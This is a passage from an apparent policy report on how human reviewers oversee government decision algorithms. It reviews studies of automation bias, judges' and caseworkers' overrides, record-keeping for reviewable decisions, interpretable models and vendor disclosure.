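Thorough testing shows a council how its homelessness tool performs on its own. But an applicant's result also depends on the officer who reads the recommendation, who may accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Researchers have studied such reviewers in laboratory experiments and in real offices. In the laboratory, researchers usually know which of the program's answers are wrong, so they can count the errors that people miss, but no one's housing is at stake. Decisions made in real offices do affect people's lives, but it is often hard to establish which ones were mistakes.

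### How to tell a good reviewer from a bad one

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, she acts on wrong advice, for example by investigating an honest claimant because the score is high. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the program didn't flag a problem, for example by passing a claim with an obviously forged payslip. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a program's sound advice, often after seeing it make a mistake. A reviewer may also show selective adherence, following the advice mainly when it fits her stereotypes. She might accept a high score for a claimant with a foreign name but question the same score for someone who reminds her of her brother.

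Two figures together describe how well an officer reviews a program's decisions. The catch rate is the share of the program's wrong decisions that the officer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right decisions that the officer makes wrong. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and two officers each review all 1,000 and change 30 decisions. The first officer corrects 25 wrong decisions and makes 5 right ones wrong, so her catch rate is 50 per cent and her false override rate is about 0.5 per cent. The second corrects 2 wrong decisions and makes 28 right ones wrong, so his catch rate is 4 per cent and his false override rate is about 3 per cent. Her review leaves 30 claims wrong, while his leaves 76, which is 26 more than the program got wrong without review.

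Both officers have an override rate of 3 per cent, so that figure cannot distinguish them, and a low rate proves nothing by itself. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that the people who use it agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it marks as likely to reoffend do so (its positive predictive value). Staff may be rubber-stamping its labels. But if reoffending is rare, a group in which 18 per cent reoffend could still deserve closer attention, and staff who agreed with the label would have been sensible. To calculate a catch rate, one would need to know which labels were wrong.

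People may also disagree about what "wrong" means. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing but were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but many people think a nineteen-year-old deserves less blame. A researcher who counts only new crimes would record this leniency as a mistaken override, though the judge might consider it just.

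### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers will catch algorithms' mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk tools for courts and child protection. The other seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but they generally call for a reviewer who can disagree with the program, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

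Green's first finding is that, according to most of the research, people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors. Officials who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations do not seem to help people use the output better, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Green thinks the job itself is part of the problem. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.

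The Dutch data protection authority wants officials to know why a program selected someone, but the evidence on explanations casts some doubt on this position. It is still reasonable for simple rules that an official can check against the file, like the one about first-time home owners. But a chart of how heavily a model weighed thirty factors may only make the score look more scientific.

The second finding is that oversight policies make poor algorithms look safe to use. An agency can cite an algorithm's accuracy when buying it, then blame the human reviewer when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it, though the chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would require agencies to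 justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it.

This second finding would partly hold even if reviewers were good at their job, because an agency could still blame them for faults in a system they did not choose. The first finding depends on the evidence, much of which comes from experiments with members of the public. Green gives only half a sentence to the main study in which officials did catch errors.

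### Laboratory experiments

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school pupils had done in a maths test. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw nine facts, such as the pupil's favourite subject and the family's social position. They chose a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. A group of 184 could adjust the prediction before submitting it, and the other 108 had to submit it unchanged.

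The people who could adjust the predictions were less likely to do so when the error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust a prediction with a large error, they tended to change it by less. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They still reported more confidence in the predictions they submitted, 48 points out of 100 compared with 41 in the other group.

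This is less surprising given that the participants saw only facts the model had already used and were not told how their earlier predictions had turned out. When a model is badly wrong about a pupil, it is often because she is unusual for someone with her profile, while the profile itself looks normal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a clerk who sees a score and the data behind it than about an officer who can telephone the claimant.

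Green had found something similar in 2019 in experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Online workers, not judges, read short profiles of defendants and predicted whether they would miss their court date or be arrested again if released. Even when shown a risk score, the workers predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not tell when the score was reliable. They also responded to it in a racially biased way, raising their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

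Civil servants did better in a Dutch experiment. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc first tested 605 people and then another 904. Neither group followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The second group did show selective adherence, following advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither bias. They suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The experiment also compared trust in algorithms with trust in experts, so it doesn't rule out that participants trusted both too much.

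Professionals did worse in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 of them, in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory program. They were about equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. This may be partly because reviewers see one applicant at a time, and discrimination often becomes visible only across many. Showing reviewers the overall figures might help, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites research in which people who saw such figures could still judge a selection process fair. It adds that EU courts have relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition to identify discrimination. A reviewer trying to apply the law would therefore have no simple number to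 check.

Training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice without making them more likely to accept right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but the cadets did not seem readier to accept right advice. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

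The timing of an algorithm's advice also affects whether reviewers catch its errors. In two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that wrong advice reduced people's accuracy, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgement. An office could hide the score until the reviewer has written down a provisional decision. She would catch more errors, but she would also have to think through every case herself.

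### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models give a reviewer an answer in fluent prose instead of a score. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who advise food stamp applicants but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers had fixed these in advance so that between 53 and 100 per cent were right.

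Caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly without the chatbot and 70 per cent with it, but wrong suggestions made them less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 mostly difficult questions for which some participants had received a wrong suggestion. The control group, which had no chatbot, got 38 per cent of these right. Caseworkers who saw a right suggestion got 73 per cent, and those who saw a wrong one about 19 per cent. If we treat the suggestion as a decision under review, the caseworkers' catch rate was about 19 per cent and their false override rate about 27 per cent.

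Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75 per cent to about 30. Many of these caseworkers presumably knew the answer but deferred to the chatbot. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). They said they followed about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement with the chatbot did not vary noticeably with its quality. As a result, caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got only 76 per cent of questions right.

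The test conditions probably understated how well the caseworkers perform. They had agreed not to look anything up, and they spent about 37 seconds on a typical question. With a real client they could open the policy manual, and a chatbot that quoted the relevant rule would show them where to look. But they may not use the chatbot much. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the same evaluation, reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week trial in real work. The test result is also a bad sign for the Home Office's asylum summaries, because an omission is harder to notice than a wrong answer.

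### Judges who depart from risk scores

The most thorough study of real overrides is Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). It covers bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, with data that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges may override it. Because the law allows them to consider only these risks, it is fairer than usual to evaluate their overrides by results.

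Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, beginning with those who have the lowest risk scores. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm also releases 80. If the algorithm's 80 would have misbehaved less often than hers, her departures from the scores did harm. The release rates have to be equal because a judge could otherwise look accurate by detaining nearly everyone. Some of the algorithm's 80 are people the judge detained, so nobody can observe what they would have done if she had released them. But defendants were assigned to judges more or less by chance, so the researchers could estimate this from what happened when more lenient judges released similar people.

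On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The best judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. However, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave far more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic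 cases. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and this did not noticeably reduce misconduct.

These are estimates of what would have happened, but they changed little when the researchers used other statistical methods and other definitions of misconduct. They support Green's view that a typical official with discretion makes worse decisions than the algorithm would. They also show that the average can hide large differences between judges. A court could in principle let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would need the results of a great many cases to identify them, because neither their experience nor their override rates would distinguish them from other judges.

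### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. If the predicted risk of a child being taken into care is high enough, a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some time after the launch, the software wrongly read parts of some families' records as zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen.

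Wrong scores often did not mislead the screeners. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 per cent of the families whose true score was higher, and to about 30 per cent of the rest. The screeners seem to have chosen well, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, against 15 per cent of the others. When a score was too high and the software wrongly marked a report for mandatory investigation, screeners declined to send investigators in 43 per cent of cases, although this meant asking a supervisor.

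That 43 per cent is a rough catch rate, and a good one compared with the laboratory results. But screeners declined 34 per cent of all the reports marked in this way, so they also declined many that the software had marked correctly. Some of those decisions may have been right, since the score covers only part of what a screener has to consider. A screener may have known, for instance, that a colleague had visited the family the week before.

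A score was "wrong" in this study if it differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data. The screeners were therefore making up for information the computer had missed, which they could find in the county's records or hear from the caller. This is a narrower task than recognising that a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular child. Most of the errors were also small. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The question matters because an office that relies on its existing staff's skills may not notice that it has stopped teaching those skills to new staff.

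Screeners in the same county also reduced racial disparities. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others (2022), which found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm alone, but was 9 per cent after workers used their judgement. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, since staff could also narrow it by overlooking Black children in danger. Ruling that out requires evidence of what happened to the children.

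Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tracked children's later hospital visits in a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. The teams that decide which families to investigate could consult a similar risk score for a random selection of reported families, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among these families' children than in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Differences in harm between ethnic groups and between income groups also appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount.

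Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal, so the researchers estimated how well it would have done. The teams with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the teams apparently also considered whether an investigation would help. For example, a family may be at high risk but gain little from a fourth professional if three already visit every week. Records of the discussions suggest that the score reduced the time teams spent searching for old reports, which left them more time to consider what had recently changed in a family. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

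### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Reviewers may also protect people from an arbitrary score. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in 2022. They trained two models to predict who would be admitted, using slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73 per cent of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each of 19,545 real applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

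For 14,305 applicants with two different scores, chance determined which score the officers saw. If the officers had deferred to the scores, applicants would have been admitted more often when the higher one was shown. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be a coincidence. This is reassuring, though slightly less so than it looks, because the statistical uncertainty leaves room for an effect of about 1.1 points. Since only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

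The experiment also does not show why the officers were so independent. They may have weighed each score carefully against essays and references, or they may have barely looked at it. There was no comparison group without scores and no agreed right answer about who deserves a place, so the results do not show how often officers caught the algorithm's errors. The university used the scores partly to help officers decide which files to read first, a very different situation from that of an official with a quota and a button marked "accept".

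### Why some reviewers do better than others

The studies that measured success differ in what the reviewers knew.

| Reviewers | Setting | What they knew that the program did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Sele and Chugunova) | Laboratory | Nothing more about the pupil | Changed the worst predictions least |
| Caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | Test questions | Their own knowledge of the rules | Missed about four in five wrong suggestions |
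| Judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Real bail decisions | What they learned about the defendant in court | One in ten beat the algorithm |
| Hotline screeners (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Real decisions, with accidental errors | The call and the correct records | Often resisted wrong scores |
| Child protection teams (Grimon and Mills) | Real decisions, in a randomised trial | The present allegation and recent changes in the family | Probably beat the algorithm |

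The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is private information, meaning relevant facts that the program lacks. Without it, a reviewer can only second-guess a calculation that a computer does better. But having private information is not enough, because all the judges had some and most used it badly. It seems to help when it bears directly on the decision, as a defendant's drug problem does, and to do harm when it is only vivid. The hotline screeners could also compare the score with the original records.

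Feedback probably matters too, although the field studies did not vary it on its own. A judge may hear about a defendant she wrongly released, but she cannot find out whether someone she jailed would have turned up for trial. She also learns less from one notorious case than she would from regular figures on how her overrides turned out. The caseworkers in Los Angeles got no feedback during their test, which may be why they never learned whether to trust their chatbot.

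Reducing reviewers' workload does not always improve their judgment. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on automated advice. But the child protection teams had only minutes for each family and did well, perhaps because they worked in groups of about five and the tool took over a tedious part of the job. A very good tool can also make people stop trying, which researchers who studied recruiters called "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes their finding that experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI.

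Reviewers also have to ration their overrides when resources are scarce. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can depart from a rule only a limited number of times. With two decisions left and one override, she should use it now only if the benefit exceeds what she can expect to gain by saving it. For example, if half of all cases need no override and the others would gain 10 points on average, saving it is worth 5 points, so she should not use it for a gain of 3. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers departed from the usual pattern to place more people in a scarce type of housing when places had recently become free. They also departed from the pattern most on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers reconstructed the "rule" here from past decisions, and staffing could explain some of the timing. Still,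 a manager who saw overrides fall in a month when housing was full might wrongly conclude that the recommendations had improved.

Incentives can make officials follow an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright attributes this to the protection a recommendation gives judges, who can say that the algorithm advised release if a defendant they released commits a robbery. In related work on Kentucky that Lee and colleagues summarise, judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

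Some experiments suggest that holding reviewers more accountable reduces automation bias, but evidence from judicial elections is discouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Voters hear about released defendants who attack someone, but almost never about detained defendants who would have come to court. A benefits office that disciplines staff for missed fraud but not for needless investigations gives its reviewers much the same reason to accept a high fraud-risk score.

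## Making the whole decision process reviewable

The hotline screeners in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores, but this did not fix the software that produced them. A screener who doubts a score may save one family from a bad decision, but she cannot easily tell whether the error is isolated or affects thousands of records. Researchers could work this out later because the county still had the scores screeners had seen and enough data to recalculate them.

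A decision process is reviewable if it leaves enough records and explanation for someone to examine and judge it afterwards. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the idea from English administrative law. Judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask how the official reached it, not whether they would have decided the same way. They can't see into her mind, so they ask whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had her facts right, and made the decision herself. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a court can ask much the same questions when an algorithm was involved, usually without anyone explaining how the model works.

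Cobbe and colleagues think researchers have concentrated too much on explaining models, because problems often start outside the model, for example when an agency uses a program for a purpose its designers never intended. These problems can be hard to discover even when nobody is hiding anything. They describe an "unwitting opacity", in which the people who buy, build and run a system never think to write down what they did.

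### One refused claim, stage by stage

In the earlier example, a woman's housing benefit claim failed because a program counted the wages of someone with the same name. Suppose that an officer signed the refusal and that, when she appeals, the council explains that her recorded income counted most against her in the model, and that she would have qualified if it had been £800 a month lower. This describes the model accurately but doesn't help her, because the income isn't hers.

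Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. During commissioning, managers should record what the system is for, why they need it, what it replaces, what risks they assessed and what they agreed with the supplier. The contract matters because a supplier may later refuse to cooperate. In Australia, one applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system was an outside company's intellectual property. In the housing benefit case, the minutes might show that the council bought the program to pick out claims for a second look. If officers now refuse claims based on its output, they are using it in a way whose risks nobody assessed.

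At the model-building stage, developers should record where the data came from, how they cleaned it and filled the gaps, which methods they tried and dropped, and how the finished model performed in tests. They should also record any proxies they used, such as a school's use of average grades to represent a student's success. Here the tribunal might find a note that the program links wage records to claims by name and year of birth because many records lacked a national insurance number. It might also find that the developers tested the model's predictions but not the linking.

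Once officials are using the system to make decisions, the office needs records of each case, including the input data, the output, the program version, what the official saw and did, and what followed, such as a letter or a stopped payment. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice tends to differ from the manual. For example, the manual may require officers to read the whole file, but the log might show that an officer had it open for 40 seconds and never opened the letter in which the claimant said she had lost her job. The log might also show that the wages recorded for her came from an employer in a town where she has never lived, and that the officer's screen displayed only the total.

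The investigation stage covers audits and disclosure. The office should record why it carried out an audit, what the auditors found, what it did about their findings and what it told outsiders. For example, an internal check the previous spring might have found the same mix-up in 30 other claims, and someone might have corrected those claims without changing the linking rule.

The tribunal could conclude from these records that the council had relied on a false fact, ignored a relevant letter and perhaps let the program decide. Even a perfect explanation of the model would have revealed none of this. The claimant might have won anyway by bringing her bank statements, and a refusal letter that named the employer might have spared her the appeal. But the employer's name is a fact about the data, so an explanation of how the model weighs income would not include it. And the tribunal could learn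 that other people have probably lost money in the same way only from the records of the linking rule and the earlier check.

An office can't make its decisions reviewable by recording everything. Huge logs are impractical to store, they hold private details that might interest the police, and a lawyer with three days to prepare may find nothing useful in 10,000 lines. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will judge them. Logging can also change how officials behave. The Polish job centre staff who rarely corrected their algorithm knew that the system recorded every correction. If an office examined hasty approvals as closely as corrections, its staff would have less reason to agree with the algorithm.

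### Whether opaque systems block review

One of Danaher's two objections to using human review to save legitimacy was that opaque or heavily layered programs may make review impossible. The housing benefit case suggests this objection is too sweeping, since the tribunal could find every fault without inspecting the model's inner workings.

But suppose that all the data about the claimant were correct, and a model combining 300 factors still gave her a high risk score. The tribunal could see which factors went in, but not whether the model had raised her score by in effect using her postcode and phone contract as a proxy for being born abroad. Good records do not overcome Danaher's objection here, so the council would have to explain the model or use one that people can follow.

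Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, advises against the approach many agencies would prefer, which is to keep the opaque model and add a second program that explains it. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a claimant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons. For example, because age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, a rule based on race could imitate a risk score fairly well even if the score never used race. It is also hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged some explanations and found that several widely used quality measures failed to detect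 the damage or even rated the damaged version higher.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends using an interpretable model from the start. Danaher had expected that a law requiring such models would sacrifice some of the benefits that lead governments to adopt algorithms. But Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, rent or number of previous offences.

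Rudin's best-known example is a model with three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial program in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence that the secrecy around COMPAS was unnecessary, but weaker evidence against opaque machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could follow it if the company published it. For learned models she relies on other research on reoffending, in which interpretable and standard methods did about equally well. She also cites her own work on power failures in New York, where the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data.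 Interpretable results helped her team correct that data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

The method behind the three rules puts an explicit price on simplicity. It searches for the set of rules with the lowest value of

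share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the accuracy that the designers are willing to give up in order to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01 and the model learns from 10,000 past claims, an extra rule gets in only if it reduces the number of misclassified claims by at least 100. A council could debate whether that is the right price, which it could hardly do with a general statement that interpretable models are less accurate.

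*Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how often making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. For the kind of tabular data that welfare offices hold, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models, the family to which Amsterdam's Smart Check belonged, remain competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when there is little of it. However, *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be interpretable beat the simplest models on nearly every data set and did as well as the opaque models on some. The simplest models therefore seem to lose some accuracy, but newer interpretable methods can recover much of it.

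Finding a good interpretable model takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For sorting cases into two classes, such as claims to flag and claims to pass, no method was consistently best. Methods that search for the simplest model also took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it does not show how much accuracy a council would lose by giving up an opaque model. But it suggests that the council would need to try several methods on its own data, which requires staff or consultants who know how.

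Rudin's case does not extend to language models. It depends on data whose columns already mean something, whereas an asylum interview is free text, so a points table could not replace the Home Office's summarising tool. An office could instead restrict a language model to copying facts into a form that the applicant can check, and leave the decision to written rules or a person. The file would then hold the original document beside the extracted facts, so a reviewer could quickly find a wrong date or sum. Omissions would be harder to find, because the applicant would have to notice that the form has no field for something she described, such as what the police did to her brother.

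Rudin sees profit as a major obstacle to interpretable models, since there is no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder alternative would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were. This requirement seems well suited to public bodies, because officials would have to try interpretable methods before they could call them inadequate. It should apply before the purchase because, as Danaher points out, reform may be very difficult once opaque systems dominate a field.

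### Whether review puts experts in charge

Danaher thinks that even if every system were interpretable, review would leave citizens dependent on experts. Very few claimants could assess a statistical model themselves, and the judges who hear their appeals would need experts too. He doubts that claimants or judges would have the confidence to challenge those experts, in which case the threat of epistocracy would replace the threat of algocracy.

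An obvious reply is that governments already rely on experts, as when a tribunal hearing a disability claim listens to doctors. Danaher answers, as before, that people should end this dependence if they can. He thinks data-mining may deepen it, because its benefits go mainly to the companies and governments that control large collections of data.

Much of what the tribunal learned in the housing benefit case required no technical expertise to understand, such as the fact that a program confused two women and that an officer did not open a letter. Expertise matters more when the dispute is about the model itself, such as whether its tests included enough people with irregular earnings. Courts have long handled such disputes by letting each side question the other's expert, but the council has a data team and the claimant may not even have a lawyer. Danaher's objection is therefore most convincing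 as a complaint about unequal access to experts. A government could reduce that inequality by paying for independent experts, though citizens would still have to take some things on trust, as they do with doctors.

### Justifying an algorithm before anyone uses it

Green would put the main control before an agency uses an algorithm. He uses the Loomis case to show how human oversight can make a doubtful program look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had misgivings about COMPAS but allowed judges to consult it if they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. If the court did not trust the program, it should have kept judges from using it.

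Green calls his alternative institutional oversight. The agency must first publish a written justification. Some uses should be forbidden however accurate the algorithm is, and he mentions predictive policing and facial recognition as ones that many scholars and communities consider unjust in themselves. For other uses, the agency must ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. Trust requires rigorous, open testing, and the standard rises with the harm a mistake could do. The answers give a starting point:

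| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm deserves trust | The algorithm decides, wholly or mainly | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |
| Algorithm does not deserve trust | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |

Adding up a household's income needs little discretion, so a well-tested program could do it. Judging whether hardship is severe enough for an exception needs a great deal, so a council would need evidence that even an excellent program improved its officers' decisions. Green would have the council obtain this evidence through experiments, ideally with members of the public first and then with officials, and keep monitoring how officials used the program after launch.

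The public or an elected body must then approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, which the city council discusses at a public meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

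The approval procedure rightly makes the agency prove its case before any claimant bears the risk. The proposed experiments are its weakest part. Members of the public in a laboratory lack the private information that officials have about real cases, so a council that began by testing them could reject a tool that its own staff would use well. The randomised trial that Grimon and Mills studied is far better evidence, but no agency can run such a trial without using the tool on real people. The procedure would therefore have to allow small trials before the final vote.

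Voting is a limited safeguard because most voters never claim housing benefit and a promise to crack down on fraud is popular. The repayment rule that ruined Dutch parents was severe for years before it became a scandal, and there is little reason to think voters would have rejected it if asked. But a vote, unlike a clerk's signature, at least makes an elected politician answerable for the choice.

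The law professor Michael Livermore is more concerned with what happens inside an agency. In The Regulatory Review, he uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support genuinely human institutions, and "algoarchy" for government that has lost the places where officials could argue and push back. He thinks isolated workers clicking "approve" in cubicles have only formal control, and that better algorithms cannot replace officials who argue with one another and with their superiors.

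In the housing benefit case, suppose five officers each deal with a claimant who denies having a job. Each officer, working alone, may assume the claimant is lying. But if the officers discuss their cases every week, they may notice that all five claimants have very common names and ask the data team why. Somebody might eventually find the same pattern in the logs, but only if they thought to look for it.

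Livermore accepts that some tasks need this friction less than others. Albania has announced that an AI system will select the suppliers for all its public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks heavy reliance on algorithms may be defensible there, given the country's corruption problem. With disability benefits, he worries that automation would bring speed and consistency but take away a caseworker's power to respond to what a claimant has lived through. He does not say how much inconsistency is worth accepting to keep that power, and a claimant with an unsympathetic caseworker might prefer the algorithm.

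### What vendors disclose and what auditors can find

An agency can justify using an algorithm only if it knows what it is buying. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local American governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions, and more than 300 public bodies use it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who had written or used them. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Twenty-two of the 39 received the lowest of three scores on training data, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy.

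The vendors had understandable reasons for saying little. Some had built their products on another company's language model and had never had access to its training data. Vendors also expected competitors to read their answers, because the coalition keeps a public registry of FactSheets. An agency may therefore learn less if it publishes the answers than if it asks in private. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but a poor basis for judging a system, for which they recommend independent audits and pilots. A city could also require vendors by contract to disclose information confidentially to its auditors. A small town would find this harder, because a vendor can more easily do without its business.

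Missing records also hamper audits. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, whose staff search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates to put forward to employers. The data contained about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so an auditor who compared only these figures would have called the system fair.

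Galdón-Clavell then looked at the stages in between. For jobs paying between 15,000 and 24,000 euros, the agency shortlisted 7.4 per cent of women and 9.5 per cent of men. For full-time jobs, the figures were 9.0 and 11.9 per cent. For part-time jobs, the rate was slightly higher for women than for men. The overall gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year could have been very misleading.

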